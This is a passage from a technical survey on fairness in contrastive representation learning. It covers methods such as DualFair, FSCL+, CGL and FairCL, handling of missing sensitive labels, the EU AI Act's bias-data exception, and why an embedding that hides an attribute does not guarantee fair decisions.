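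The conditional loss was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it could use only the 5% of images with sensitive labels, whereas normally every image has one. The researchers also chose each method's settings using validation images that had target labels. Someone who doesn't know the later task can't do that and would have to guess how much weight to give the adversary.

### Generated counterfactuals as positives

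The loss would again penalize encoding gender if each anchor had a positive of the other gender. FSCL uses the target label to find one, while *DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) generates one. For each person in a table of data, a model estimates what that person's row would look like if their gender were different. This counterfactual is the positive, and the negatives are people of the anchor's own gender. In a standard contrastive loss, encoding gender would then move the positive away and the negatives closer, raising the loss by $2q$ per unit of step, where $q$ is again the negatives' share of the denominator.

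The generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a short code and reconstructs the row from it. An adversary removes the sensitive attribute from the code, and the decoder receives the attribute as a separate input. To make a counterfactual, the generator keeps the code and changes the attribute. This can also change other columns, as in one example from the Adult dataset where age and family relationship changed along with gender. Another loss term trains the generator to return roughly the original row when the attribute is flipped twice.

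DualFair promotes two kinds of fairness. It pulls each person's embedding towards that of their counterfactual to promote counterfactual fairness, which requires the same decision for both. For demographic parity, it uses a term that makes each sensitive group's embeddings follow the same bell-shaped distribution, instead of the usual comparison with negatives. To preserve useful information, a third term trains the encoder to keep a row's embedding similar when half of its non-sensitive values are replaced with another person's.

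Han and colleagues compared seven fair representation methods on six datasets. DualFair had the best average rank across accuracy and fairness measures (2.6), followed by L-MIFR (3.9). The table compares DualFair with logistic regression on the raw data for the four classification tasks, with gender as the sensitive attribute. COMPAS is about whether defendants reoffend, and LSAC is about law school admission.

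| Data | AUROC, raw data | AUROC, DualFair | Parity gap, raw data | Parity gap, DualFair | Equalized odds gap, raw data | Equalized odds gap, DualFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.906 | 0.800 | 0.193 | 0.029 | 0.176 | 0.044 |
| German Credit | 0.758 | 0.729 | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.107 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS | 0.735 | 0.724 | 0.118 | 0.040 | 0.173 | 0.062 |
| LSAC | 0.852 | 0.779 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.024 |

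The generated counterfactuals used as positives added little to group fairness beyond the distribution term. On the Adult dataset, the parity gap was 0.12 with neither term, 0.04 with the distribution term alone, and 0.03 with both. The counterfactuals had a clearer effect on the average difference between predictions for a person and their counterfactual, which fell from 0.08 to 0.06. That measure depends on how realistic the generated rows are, since nobody can observe a real counterfactual.

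### What does removing the attribute cost?

Without target labels, training provides no information about which of the features correlated with gender a later task will need. In the Adult dataset, family relationship reveals a person's gender but also helps predict income. A loss that hides gender will tend to weaken the information useful for predicting income too.

In Han and colleagues' tests on the Adult dataset, each improvement in fairness came with a less useful embedding. SCARF, an ordinary contrastive method, had an AUROC of 0.90 and a parity gap of 0.19. Conditional InfoNCE had 0.83 and 0.09, and DualFair had 0.80 and 0.03. Conditional InfoNCE's AUROC was only 0.69 in the 2021 paper, so its usefulness evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. Where base rates differ between groups, some errors are unavoidable under demographic parity.

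On ColorMNIST, by contrast, background colour is unrelated to the digit, and removing it raised accuracy. Removing speaker information likewise raised accuracy on phonemes. These tests show that the methods can remove an irrelevant attribute, but they can't show what happens when the attribute is correlated with the task, which is when fairness is usually a concern.

On CelebA, hiding gender reduced accuracy no more without target labels than with them. For attractiveness, the unlabelled version of FSCL was 1.1 points less accurate than SimCLR, while the original was 1.4 points less accurate than SupCon. Training without labels reduced accuracy more than hiding gender did, as SimCLR was 4.8 points less accurate than SupCon. Labels also helped fairness, with FSCL cutting the gap by 62% with them and by 50% without them.

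Tsai, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that performance may drop if the attribute carries information vital to the task. For example, an embedding that hides sex would make it harder for a hospital to predict a disease that is much more common in women. They also note that it isn't always clear which variable to condition on. A developer who doesn't know the later task has to make that choice for everyone who uses the embedding.

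### Image-text models

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns by using each image's caption as its positive. Training therefore needs no target labels, and users later describe the classes they want in words. Much of the recent fairness work corrects the finished model's embeddings instead of changing the contrastive loss. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) compares four such methods on a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. On CelebA, the methods reduced the largest equalized odds gap between combinations of gender and age from 30.0 to between 21.4 and 24.9, but the average gap fell only from 15.3 to about 14, and the F1 score dropped from 60.7 to about 56. On FACET, another collection of photographs of people, F1 fell by 8 to 10 points, while the largest gap between genders fell only from 48.9 to about 47. These trade-offs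 look worse than those of the best methods that change the training, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

Researchers disagree about whether to correct CLIP's image encoder or its text encoder. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), correcting only the image encoder eliminated the measured gender gap in one test and cut it from 0.30 to 0.08 in a harder one, about as much as correcting the whole model. The paper concludes that the image encoder is more biased. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) finds that the better choice depends on the version of CLIP. Its method, DebiasLens, worked better on the text encoder of a smaller model and on the image encoder of a larger one that takes higher-resolution images. DebiasLens trains without sensitive labels, which the conditional losses need for choosing negatives.

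## What can be done when sensitive attributes are partly or wholly unknown?

FSCL and the conditional losses use the sensitive attribute to choose an anchor's negatives, so they require it for every training example. Real datasets often record it for only some people or for nobody. Methods that address this either make more use of a few labels or replace the labels with an assumption that can be wrong.

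### Why the labels are missing

Tables of personal data often record gender or age, but collections of photographs usually don't, so someone has to label each image. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, cite this labelling work and privacy law as reasons for missing labels. Under privacy law, a company may need each person's permission to collect such data and can't store it indefinitely. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, add that some people refuse to answer and some organisations never kept a record.

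The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin and health. Age and gender, the attributes in most of the experiments below, aren't special categories, but the ordinary rules on personal data still cover them. The EU widened an exception for work on bias when it amended its AI Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do this only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must limit re-use of the data, keep them secure and delete them after correcting the bias. Article 4a also extends the exception to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

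In January 2026, the European data protection authorities asked that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary (National Law Review). The final agreement restored that standard (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), and the amendment took effect on 27 July (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). The exception gives developers a legal basis for using sensitive data, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reveal their ethnicity.

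### FSCL+ with some of the labels

Park and colleagues tested two ways of training on CelebA when every photograph has a target label (attractiveness) but only some have a gender label. The first applies FSCL+ to the photographs with a gender label and SupCon to the rest. The second trains a gender classifier on the photographs with gender labels, uses it to fill in the missing labels, and then applies FSCL+ to all the photographs. Each cell shows the equalized odds gap in percentage points, followed by accuracy in per cent.

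| Share with gender labels | FSCL+ on labelled photographs only | FSCL+ with predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 / 79.1 | not needed |
| One half | 13.4 / 79.3 | 12.8 / 79.4 |
| One quarter | 18.7 / 80.0 | 13.4 / 79.5 |
| One tenth | 20.7 / 80.2 | 16.5 / 79.6 |
| One twentieth | 23.4 / 80.6 | 18.8 / 78.5 |

Removing half the gender labels doubled the gap under either strategy. With fewer labels, predicting the missing ones was clearly better, and prediction with a quarter of the labels did as well as no prediction with half. Even the worst result in the table improves on SupCon, which uses no gender labels and had a gap of 30.5.

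Park and colleagues point out that FSCL+ with 5% of the labels outperformed SupCon with an adversary and all the labels, which had a gap of 21.0 and an accuracy of 76.6%. This is true of the version of FSCL+ that used predicted labels. Without them, FSCL+ was 4 points more accurate than SupCon with the adversary, but its gap was larger, at 23.4.

The first strategy probably weakens so quickly because too few photographs in each batch have gender labels. One twentieth of CelebA's training set is about 8,100 photographs, or an average of six per batch of 128. If batches are random, nearly half contain no gender-labelled photograph of an attractive man, and FSCL+ depends on comparisons with such photographs.

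### What wrong predictions do to the loss

Predicted labels solve the problem of small numbers but introduce errors, and FSCL+ is sensitive to these errors when groups differ in size. For example, 100 attractive people from the 8:2 data would include 80 women and 20 men. If the gender classifier mislabels 10% of each group, it labels 26 people as men, eight of whom are women. FSCL+ then gives those 26 people as much total weight as the other 74.

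With correct labels, encoding gender raises the FSCL+ loss by 1 per unit of step. The same calculation gives an initial rise of 0.84 when 2% of the labels are wrong and only about 0.29 when 10% are wrong, so using a predictor that is 90% accurate can remove most of the penalty.

The errors also tend to depend on the target label. In biased data, attractiveness helps predict gender, so a gender classifier is likely to make more mistakes on attractive men and unattractive women. If it labels an attractive man as a woman, his negatives are unattractive women. Encoding his real gender moves those negatives away and lowers his loss, so training rewards encoding gender, which FSCL is meant to discourage. In the extreme case, a classifier that labeled every attractive face a woman and every other face a man would leave all anchors without negatives, and FSCL couldn't be trained.

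### Random labels for uncertain cases

Jung, Chun and Moon's method, called CGL (confidence-based group label assignment), uses a predicted label only when the classifier is confident. It has four steps:

1. Divide the examples that have sensitive labels into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train a classifier on the first part to predict the sensitive attribute.
3. On the second part, find the confidence threshold that best separates the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones.
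4. For each unlabelled example, keep the prediction if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, draw a label at random, using the attribute's proportions among labelled examples with the same target label.

In CelebA's training set, 77% of the people labelled attractive are women. A face labelled attractive but of uncertain gender would therefore get the label "woman" with a probability of about 0.77. Any fairness method can then use the completed labels.

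A random label can be better than a best guess, which treats a 55% probability as certainty. Jung and colleagues prove that, with two sensitive groups and an ideal classifier, there is a confidence threshold at which random labels distort each uncertain example's contribution to the fairness gap less than best guesses do. They also prove that giving random labels to a set of examples has the same effect on the measured gap as leaving those examples out. The second result doesn't carry over exactly to FSCL, because FSCL still uses a randomly labelled face as an anchor and a negative.

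Training a fairness method only on the data with sensitive labels can produce a less fair model than ordinary training on all the data. This happened with FairHSIC on UTK Face when 10% of the sensitive labels were available. For MFD, the distillation method that came closest to FSCL+ in 2022, replacing labelled-only training with CGL raised accuracy by 8.2 points and cut the accuracy gap between sensitive groups with the same target label by 8.8 points. When the original training set was fully labelled, adding another collection of faces without sensitive labels raised accuracy by 0.9 points and cut the gap by 5.5.

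CGL assumes that confidence indicates correctness and that the labelled people resemble the rest. The second assumption is doubtful when people choose whether to disclose the sensitive attribute. If mostly younger women reveal their gender, for example, a classifier trained on them may make high-confidence errors on older women, and the threshold won't catch these errors because the validation data has the same bias.

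Kenfack and colleagues apply the fairness constraint only to people whose attribute they can predict with low uncertainty. They reason that it is hard for a model to discriminate by an attribute that is hard to infer. They estimate uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the results vary. Across five datasets, this gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than using ordinary predicted labels, and on most benchmarks it also did better than using the true labels. The method isn't contrastive, but one could select FSCL's training examples in the same way.

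### Generating the missing comparison

FSCL uses predicted labels directly, so errors in those labels affect its training. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this in *Fairness-Aware Contrastive Learning with Partially Annotated Sensitive Attributes*. Their method, FairCL, uses the few available labels to train an image editor that produces a male and a female version of the face in a photograph. The encoder then trains on these pairs, without needing a gender label for the original photograph. DualFair does something similar for tabular data but needs a sensitive label for every example.

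The editor is a generative network with an encoder and a decoder. Its training loss has three parts, which reward realistic images, images that show the requested gender, and keeping everything else the same. Because only 5% of the photographs are labeled, the editor and a gender classifier have to train each other. The classifier labels more photographs, and the editor trains on those with confident labels. The editor then generates faces whose gender is known because it was requested, and the classifier trains on the convincing ones. The cycle repeats until it yields no new confident labels.

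In the contrastive loss, each face's positive is the same face with the other gender, and its negatives are other people's faces with the same gender. Encoding gender therefore raises the loss by 2 per unit of step. This penalty doesn't depend on how skewed the original data are, because every face has a counterpart.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CelebA, using sensitive labels for 5% of the photographs and training a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings. FSCL and Group DRO also had target labels for that 5%, while the other methods trained their encoders without target labels. Each cell shows the equalized odds gap and accuracy for predicting attractiveness. In the last column, the gap is the largest between any two combinations of gender and age.

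| Method | Gender | Gender and age |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 36.2 / 77.1 | 39.6 / 77.7 |
| CGL with an adversary | 21.3 / 73.4 | 26.9 / 73.8 |
| CGL with Group DRO | 14.2 / 73.8 | 21.9 / 71.4 |
| CGL with FSCL | 17.4 / 75.3 | 25.6 / 74.0 |
| FairCL | 16.8 / 75.3 | 24.5 / 74.1 |

FairCL and CGL with FSCL have nearly the same results in both columns. For gender and age together, both reduce SimCLR's gap by more than a third, but their accuracy is nearly 4 points lower. FairCL has the practical advantage of needing no target labels. Group DRO was again the fairest method and, for gender and age, the least accurate.

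FairCL can trade more accuracy for fairness without target labels. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the projection head's output, then gives more weight in the contrastive loss to the dimensions the classifier relies on. Strengthening this weighting lowered the gap for gender from 16.8 to 14.6 and accuracy from 75.3% to 74.2%. The general approach also works without negatives. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to BYOL, a self-supervised method that uses only positives, the gap for gender fell from 38.8 to 19.2.

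The method assumes that the editor changes only gender. In CelebA, more than 80% of women but fewer than 1% of men wear lipstick, so the editor sometimes adds lipstick when it makes a male face female. The encoder then learns to ignore lipstick too, and a later classifier can't predict lipstick accurately. The editor leaves big noses, which are less strongly tied to gender, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues warn that the approach may work less well on images that are harder to generate than faces.

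SoFCLR, the adversarial method of Qi and colleagues, also works with labels for 5% of the photographs. These studies don't compare it with FairCL in a shared set-up, so there is little basis for preferring either on fairness. SoFCLR needs no editor, which makes it simpler to apply to data for which no good one exists.

### Training on the worst losses

Without sensitive labels, a method needs another way to find the people whom the model serves badly. *Self-Supervised Fair Representation Learning without Demographics* (Chai and Wang, 2022) uses the classification loss for this. They reasoned that members of a badly served sensitive group should be common among the examples with the highest losses.

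The method needs target labels, but only for a validation set that is much smaller than the training set. The encoder first trains on the validation set with SupCon. It then trains on the unlabelled data with the SimCLR loss, giving each example a weight that changes at every step:

$$v_i \propto \max\big(0,\; \nabla_\theta \ell_i \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the contrastive loss of training example $i$, $\ell_{\text{worst}}$ is the average of the $k$ largest classification losses on the validation set, and $\theta$ are the encoder's parameters. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ shows how changing the parameters would change a loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from example $i$ also helps the worst validation cases, so the example gets a large weight. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the example gets a weight of zero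 for that step.

Chai and Wang prove that the validation loss falls steadily until it converges if the learning rates are small enough. The theorem doesn't involve sensitive groups, so the evidence for fairness must come from experiments. The table shows equalized odds gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs. TAC is a supervised method that uses a sensitive attribute, and the last column shows its results when the researchers gave it a different attribute from the one they tested it on.

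| Data and sensitive attribute | Ordinary contrastive learning | Chai and Wang | TAC, correct attribute | TAC, wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 20.6 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| COMPAS, race | 38.3 | 24.4 | 4.7 | 29.7 |
| Adult, gender | 22.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 21.4 |
| Adult, race | 22.3 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 20.7 |
| CelebA attractiveness, gender | 20.6 | 16.2 | 10.2 | 19.6 |
| CelebA gender, age | 14.4 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 12.3 |

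Weighting by the worst losses cut the gap by 22% to 36% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. TAC with the correct attribute cut the gap by at least half every time, but it also had all the target labels, so the sensitive labels may not account for the whole reduction. With the wrong attribute, TAC was less fair than Chai and Wang's method in all six tests. A developer who corrects for race may leave a gap between women and men almost unchanged, and a method that doesn't need a specified attribute avoids having to choose one.

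Some of the gains are uncertain. On CelebA attractiveness, the baseline's gap had a reported variation of 5.5 points, which is larger than the 4.5-point improvement.

The assumption fails when high losses have another cause, such as blurred photographs or mistaken labels. A method that concentrates on these examples will learn from noise. Equal losses also don't guarantee equalized odds. If all the errors for women are false positives and all the errors for men are false negatives, the average loss can be the same for both groups while their false positive and false negative rates differ greatly.

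Biased labels are especially dangerous because the validation labels guide all of training. In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on COMPAS without giving it race. The racial gaps in its error rates were at most 13 points when its confidence was below 60%, but 35 to 37 points when its confidence was above 80%. The researchers attribute this to the classifier having learned the bias in the recorded outcomes. Their method, which isn't contrastive, uses a second classifier that starts from the low-confidence examples to guide the main one.

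### Borrowing balance from another dataset

Ramachandran and Rattani (2024), in *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, rely on the choice of training images. They start with a large pool of unlabelled faces and FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 faces balanced by race. They use CLIP, an image-text model, to produce an embedding of every image. For each face in FairFace, they then retrieve a few of the most similar faces from the pool, hoping that the resulting set will share FairFace's balance. Removing duplicates and low-quality images leaves about 200,000 faces.

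For each face, CLIP then predicts 40 attributes modelled on CelebA's list. The ResNet-18 encoder trains on the average of the SupCon losses, one for each attribute. A second version adds Chai and Wang's weighting, using confident CLIP predictions in place of a labelled validation set.

The researchers tested the embeddings on predicting gender in FairFace, with race as the sensitive attribute:

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Lowest accuracy in any sensitive group |
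|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.7 | 10.4 | 70.5 |
| BYOL | 86.1 | 10.0 | 71.5 |
| Supervised, from scratch | 90.3 | 7.2 | 80.2 |
| Supervised, pre-trained on ImageNet | 94.2 | 3.2 | 88.7 |
| Pipeline without weighting | 91.1 | 6.2 | 84.2 |
| Pipeline with weighting | 91.4 | 7.1 | 82.7 |

The pipeline was much fairer and more accurate than the other self-supervised methods, but the weighting made it slightly less fair. Ramachandran and Rattani suggest that CLIP's labels were too noisy to replace a manually labelled validation set. They also applied the weighting only late in training, to save time. An ordinary supervised network pre-trained on ImageNet outperformed both versions on every measure, though it had been trained on over a million additional labelled images.

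On CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the unweighted pipeline had a gap of 19.9 for attractiveness, compared with 26.5 for SimCLR. For high cheekbones, its gap of 15.3 was no better than BYOL's 14.6. A limited effect is unsurprising because CelebA's 40 attributes include gender. If the pipeline used all 40, one of its 40 losses directly rewarded encoding gender.

The approach still relies on sensitive labels, reusing those that FairFace's creators collected. It assumes that faces with similar CLIP embeddings will preserve FairFace's balance and that CLIP labels everyone equally well. If CLIP makes more mistakes about whether darker-skinned people are smiling, the encoder will learn those mistakes. Ramachandran and Rattani acknowledge that biases in CLIP may persist and suspect that a fairer encoder would give better results.

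Of the newer methods described earlier, FairNet (2025) can do without sensitive labels at test time and DebiasLens (2026) in training.

### Why an audit still needs some true labels

All these studies used true sensitive labels for the test data to measure fairness. A developer who has no such labels can train with the same methods but can't tell whether they worked. Measuring the gap with predicted attributes instead can give badly wrong results.

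Suppose a test set has 100 truly attractive women and 100 truly attractive men. The classifier under audit recognises 90 of the women and 70 of the men, so the gap in true positive rates is 20 points. The auditor estimates gender with a predictor that is 90% accurate, which means 20 mistakes among the 200 people. The result depends on which 20:

| People with the wrong predicted gender | True positive rate, "women" | True positive rate, "men" | Measured gap |
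|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 10 women and 10 men at random | 88% | 72% | 16 points |
| 20 men whom the classifier recognised as attractive | 92% | 63% | 29 points |
| 20 men whom the classifier missed | 75% | 88% | 13 points in favour of men |

Random errors in the predicted attribute make the gap look smaller, but errors correlated with the classifier's decisions can exaggerate or even reverse it. Such correlations are plausible because the attribute predictor and the classifier may use the same cues, such as make-up or long hair. The three imperfect predictors are equally accurate, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which case applies. Consistent with this, Kenfack and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Pranjal Awasthi and others that neither the most accurate attribute classifier nor one with equal error rates necessarily gives the best estimate of bias.

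Errors that depend on the target label can also create a parity gap where none exists. In a dataset of 100 women and 100 men, with half of each group labelled attractive, a classifier that makes no mistakes gives a positive prediction to 50% of each group. If the gender predictor labels 10 of the 50 attractive men as women, the rates become 55% for apparent women and 44% for apparent men, so an audit using the predicted genders would show a gap of about 10 points.

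The remedy is a sample of people whose target label and sensitive attribute are both known, which Kenfack and colleagues also assume in order to estimate true disparities. It can be much smaller than a training set. With 100 truly positive people of each gender and the rates above, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 11 points, and with 1,000 of each it is about 3. The sample must represent the people on whom the system will be used, so volunteers may not be enough. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, so it may have to collect a new sample for a later audit.

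### Which methods suit which labels

The table gives results for attractiveness and gender on CelebA, where every approach has been tested. The studies differ in set-up and in how they compute the gap, so each result appears next to the gap for ordinary contrastive learning in the same study.

| Sensitive labels in training | Target labels for training the encoder | Usable methods | Evidence: gap with ordinary contrastive learning → gap with the method |
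|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | FSCL+, and the other losses that use both labels | FSCL+: 30.5 → 6.5 |
| All | None | FSCL without target labels, conditional InfoNCE, FARE | FSCL without target labels: 29.4 → 14.8 |
| 5% | All | FSCL+ with predicted labels, or CGL with a fairness method | FSCL+ with predicted labels: 30.5 → 18.8 |
| 5% | None | FairCL, SoFCLR | FairCL: 36.2 → 16.8; SoFCLR: 26.6 → 14.9 |
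| None | Validation set only | Chai and Wang's weighting | 20.6 → 16.2 |
| None, but a balanced reference collection | None, predicted by CLIP | Ramachandran and Rattani's pipeline | 26.5 → 19.9 |

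## Does an embedding that hides the attribute give fair decisions?

An embedding that hides the attribute does not necessarily give fair decisions. Even if it hides gender perfectly, a classifier trained on it can have very different error rates for women and men. Papers on fair embeddings tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that nobody can recover the sensitive attribute from the embedding, that one particular classifier makes errors at equal rates across groups, and that every classifier anyone later trains on the embedding will do so.

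### Hidden gender, unequal errors

Take 100 women and 100 men, with half of each truly positive, and an encoder that maps everyone to one of two points:

| People at point 1 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Truly negative | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

An attacker who sees only the point can't guess gender with more than 50% accuracy, because each point holds as many women as men. The most accurate classifier predicts "yes" at point 1, which gives exact demographic parity. But its true positive rate is 90% for women and 60% for men, and its false positive rate is 10% for women and 40% for men, so the equalized odds gap is 30 percentage points. An encoder could produce this embedding by learning features that describe women's faces better than men's.

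Another embedding puts 40 of the 50 positives and 10 of the 50 negatives of each gender at point 1. It also stores gender as a second number, so leakage is 100%. The most accurate classifier doesn't use that number, because a person at point 1 has an 80% chance of being positive whatever their gender, and its equalized odds gap is zero. Replacing this embedding with the one in the table reduces leakage from 100% to chance but increases the gap from zero to 30 points.

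In the extreme case, the encoder would map women with positive labels and men with negative labels to one point, and everyone else to another. Gender would be unpredictable from the embedding, but a classifier could accept every woman with a positive label and no man with one. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call it a common misunderstanding that removing sensitive information makes predictions fair by every definition. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) also finds that predictions can be unfair even when the target label and the sensitive attribute are independent.

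### Does lower leakage go with smaller gaps in practice?

Shen, Han and colleagues, who developed the subtracted loss, tested this in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022). They trained eight kinds of classifier on the tweet and biography tasks, with five runs each. Two were contrastive, one using the subtracted loss and the other a variant that subtracts the attribute loss separately within each target label. FairBatch and EOGLB don't constrain the embedding, and are designed to equalise outcomes by changing how often examples appear in training or how much they count. Gate gives the model the attribute instead of hiding it, and balances the training data so that the model doesn't learn a misleading correlation.

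Gaps are root mean square gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points. Leakage is a non-linear attacker's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Tweets, gap | Tweets, leakage | Biographies, gap | Biographies, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.8 | 87.9 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Null-space projection | 14.4 | 86.7 | 11.4 | 97.6 |
| Three adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| Gate | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
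| FairBatch | 9.4 | 88.4 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| EOGLB | 9.9 | 85.7 | 11.6 | 97.2 |
| Subtracted loss | 11.9 | 54.2 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Subtracted loss within labels | 15.9 | 80.1 | 14.8 | 84.9 |

Gate's embedding fully reveals the protected attribute, but Gate is among the fairest methods on both tasks. On biographies, the subtracted loss leaks the least about the attribute but has the largest fairness gap, slightly larger than with no correction.

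Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between hiding the attribute and having a small gap. It was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies, and they conclude that there is no meaningful relationship. I put less weight on these coefficients than on the two counterexamples. The researchers sorted the methods into five families, fitted a bell curve to each family's runs and drew 20,000 random points from each curve, but the resulting 100,000 points carry no more information than the five families themselves. They had also tuned every method partly for a small gap, which leaves less variation in the gap for leakage to explain. Developers usually have to decide whether to strengthen a single method, and the coefficients don't measure the effect of doing so.

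In the same paper, the researchers looked again at why the contrastive method struggled with 28 occupations, this time adding occupations two at a time. On a combined measure of accuracy and fairness, the contrastive methods were among the best with two occupations, competitive with four and six, and the worst with eight. This supports their explanation better than the earlier test with nurses and surgeons did, although each new pair also had its own gender imbalance and added training data.

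Leakage measures what an embedding contains, and a classifier may not use all of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares two networks trained on CelebA to recognise blond hair. One was trained on nearly balanced data, and the other on 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. A linear attacker predicted gender from their embeddings about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.972 for the balanced network and 0.982 for the biased one. Yet the biased network's accuracy for its worst-served group was far lower than the balanced network's. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, draw a similar distinction for text. A language model's associations between protected attributes and loaded words can be independent of whether it performs equally well for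 everyone.

### What a linear attacker misses

Low leakage is also weak evidence that an embedding hides the attribute if the attacker is weak. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The two numbers always have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Neither number alone helps an attacker guess gender, and the average embedding is (0, 0) for both genders, but an attacker that compares the signs would always guess correctly.

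Logistic regression, the usual linear attacker, scores people by a weighted sum of the two numbers. With equal averages, the best fit gives both numbers a weight of zero, so it performs at chance, although a straight line chosen by hand could get three of the four combinations right. A small neural network can learn to compare the signs and will be right every time.

This matters for contrastive methods because the subtracted loss brings the average embeddings of women and men together, and logistic regression relies on the difference between those averages. A linear test would therefore understate the leakage. In this case, though, leakage was also low under the harder test. The non-linear attacker recovered dialect from the tweet embeddings 54.2% of the time, close to the 55.8% a linear attacker achieved in the team's 2021 paper.

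The 2022 paper compared one linear attacker with eight non-linear ones on ordinary cross-entropy embeddings. On tweets, the linear attacker reached 84.8% and the non-linear ones between 87.0% and 87.9%. On biographies, the linear attacker reached 96.6% and the others about 98%. The differences are small because the linear attacker could already recover so much of the attribute. They can be much larger once a method has removed the information a linear attacker can use, as with word embeddings, where 85.0% was recovered after null-space projection.

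### Can an embedding make every later classifier fair?

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful embedding can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier on every population. The proof holds however the encoder was trained. A later version was published as *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022).

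Any classifier that doesn't give everybody the same answer has a parity gap of 100 points on some population. Such a classifier must accept someone in one sensitive group and reject someone in the other. Suppose the groups are women and men. If the classifier gives different answers to different women, any man completes such a pair, and if it treats all women alike, some man must get the other answer. When the woman is accepted and the man rejected, a population made up half of people like her and half of people like him gives the 100-point gap, because the classifier accepts every woman and no man. Only a useless embedding, one that maps everyone to the same point, rules this out.

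The population in the proof is artificial, but milder shifts also create a parity gap. In the first two-point embedding, half the women and half the men were at point 1. If 70% of the women and 40% of the men who respond to a job advertisement are at point 1, the same encoder and classifier have a parity gap of 30 percentage points.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the danger of a shift between training data and applicants with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one sensitive group and 37 from the other, when the training data had 10,000 and 20,000. A change in group sizes alone does no harm, because parity compares the share accepted within each group. The guarantee fails when the kind of people within a group changes, as it easily could between two bank branches.

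Even when the population stays the same, it is provably impossible for an embedding to allow perfect accuracy on two different tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both, unless both tasks have equal base rates across sensitive groups. For example, suppose an embedding allows perfect predictions of both "attractive" and "blond hair". A malicious user can present the blond hair classifier's predictions as judgments of attractiveness. If attractive women are blond more often than attractive men, the true positive rates differ between women and men, which violates equalized odds.

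Their results also limit what an audit of an embedding alone can establish. Two features can each be unable to support an unfair classifier but together support a maximally unfair one, much as the two signs above reveal gender only in combination. A buyer who combines an embedding with another dataset may therefore invalidate a guarantee that was true when the seller made it.

The theorems on guarantees mostly concern a user who wants to discriminate. The evidence is better for the more ordinary user who just wants accurate predictions. The method in *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) penalises statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute. On CelebA, it cut the gap between women and men in the true positive rate for "young" from 26.7 points to 2.4, although accuracy fell from 85.0% to 79.5%. The researchers then froze the encoder and replaced the original classifier with a new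 one trained for accuracy alone. Across five datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points and most of the large fairness gains persisted. Freezing the encoder is essential, since retraining FSCL+'s encoder brought most of its bias back.

### Guarantees for a stated population

The impossibility results cover all possible populations. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli instead assume that the population is fixed, and conclude that the safe tasks are those the embedding predicts well. If every point in the embedding corresponds to one true label, and women and men have the same distribution over the points, then women and men with the same label also have the same distribution over the points. Equalized odds then holds along with parity.

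An embedding can hide the attribute completely and predict the label perfectly only when the groups have equal base rates. When it falls short of either, seven measures of unfairness have proven upper bounds, in proportion to how much the embedding reveals about the attribute and how poorly it predicts the label. The two-point embedding in the table hid gender completely but predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time, so the bounds allowed the 30-point gap.

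Such bounds still have to come from data, and an estimate from a training set can be too optimistic. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose a maximum parity gap $\varepsilon$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The aim is an encoder for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no later classifier has a parity gap above $\varepsilon$. Their procedure, FRG, works as follows:

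1. Set aside part of the training data for a final test.
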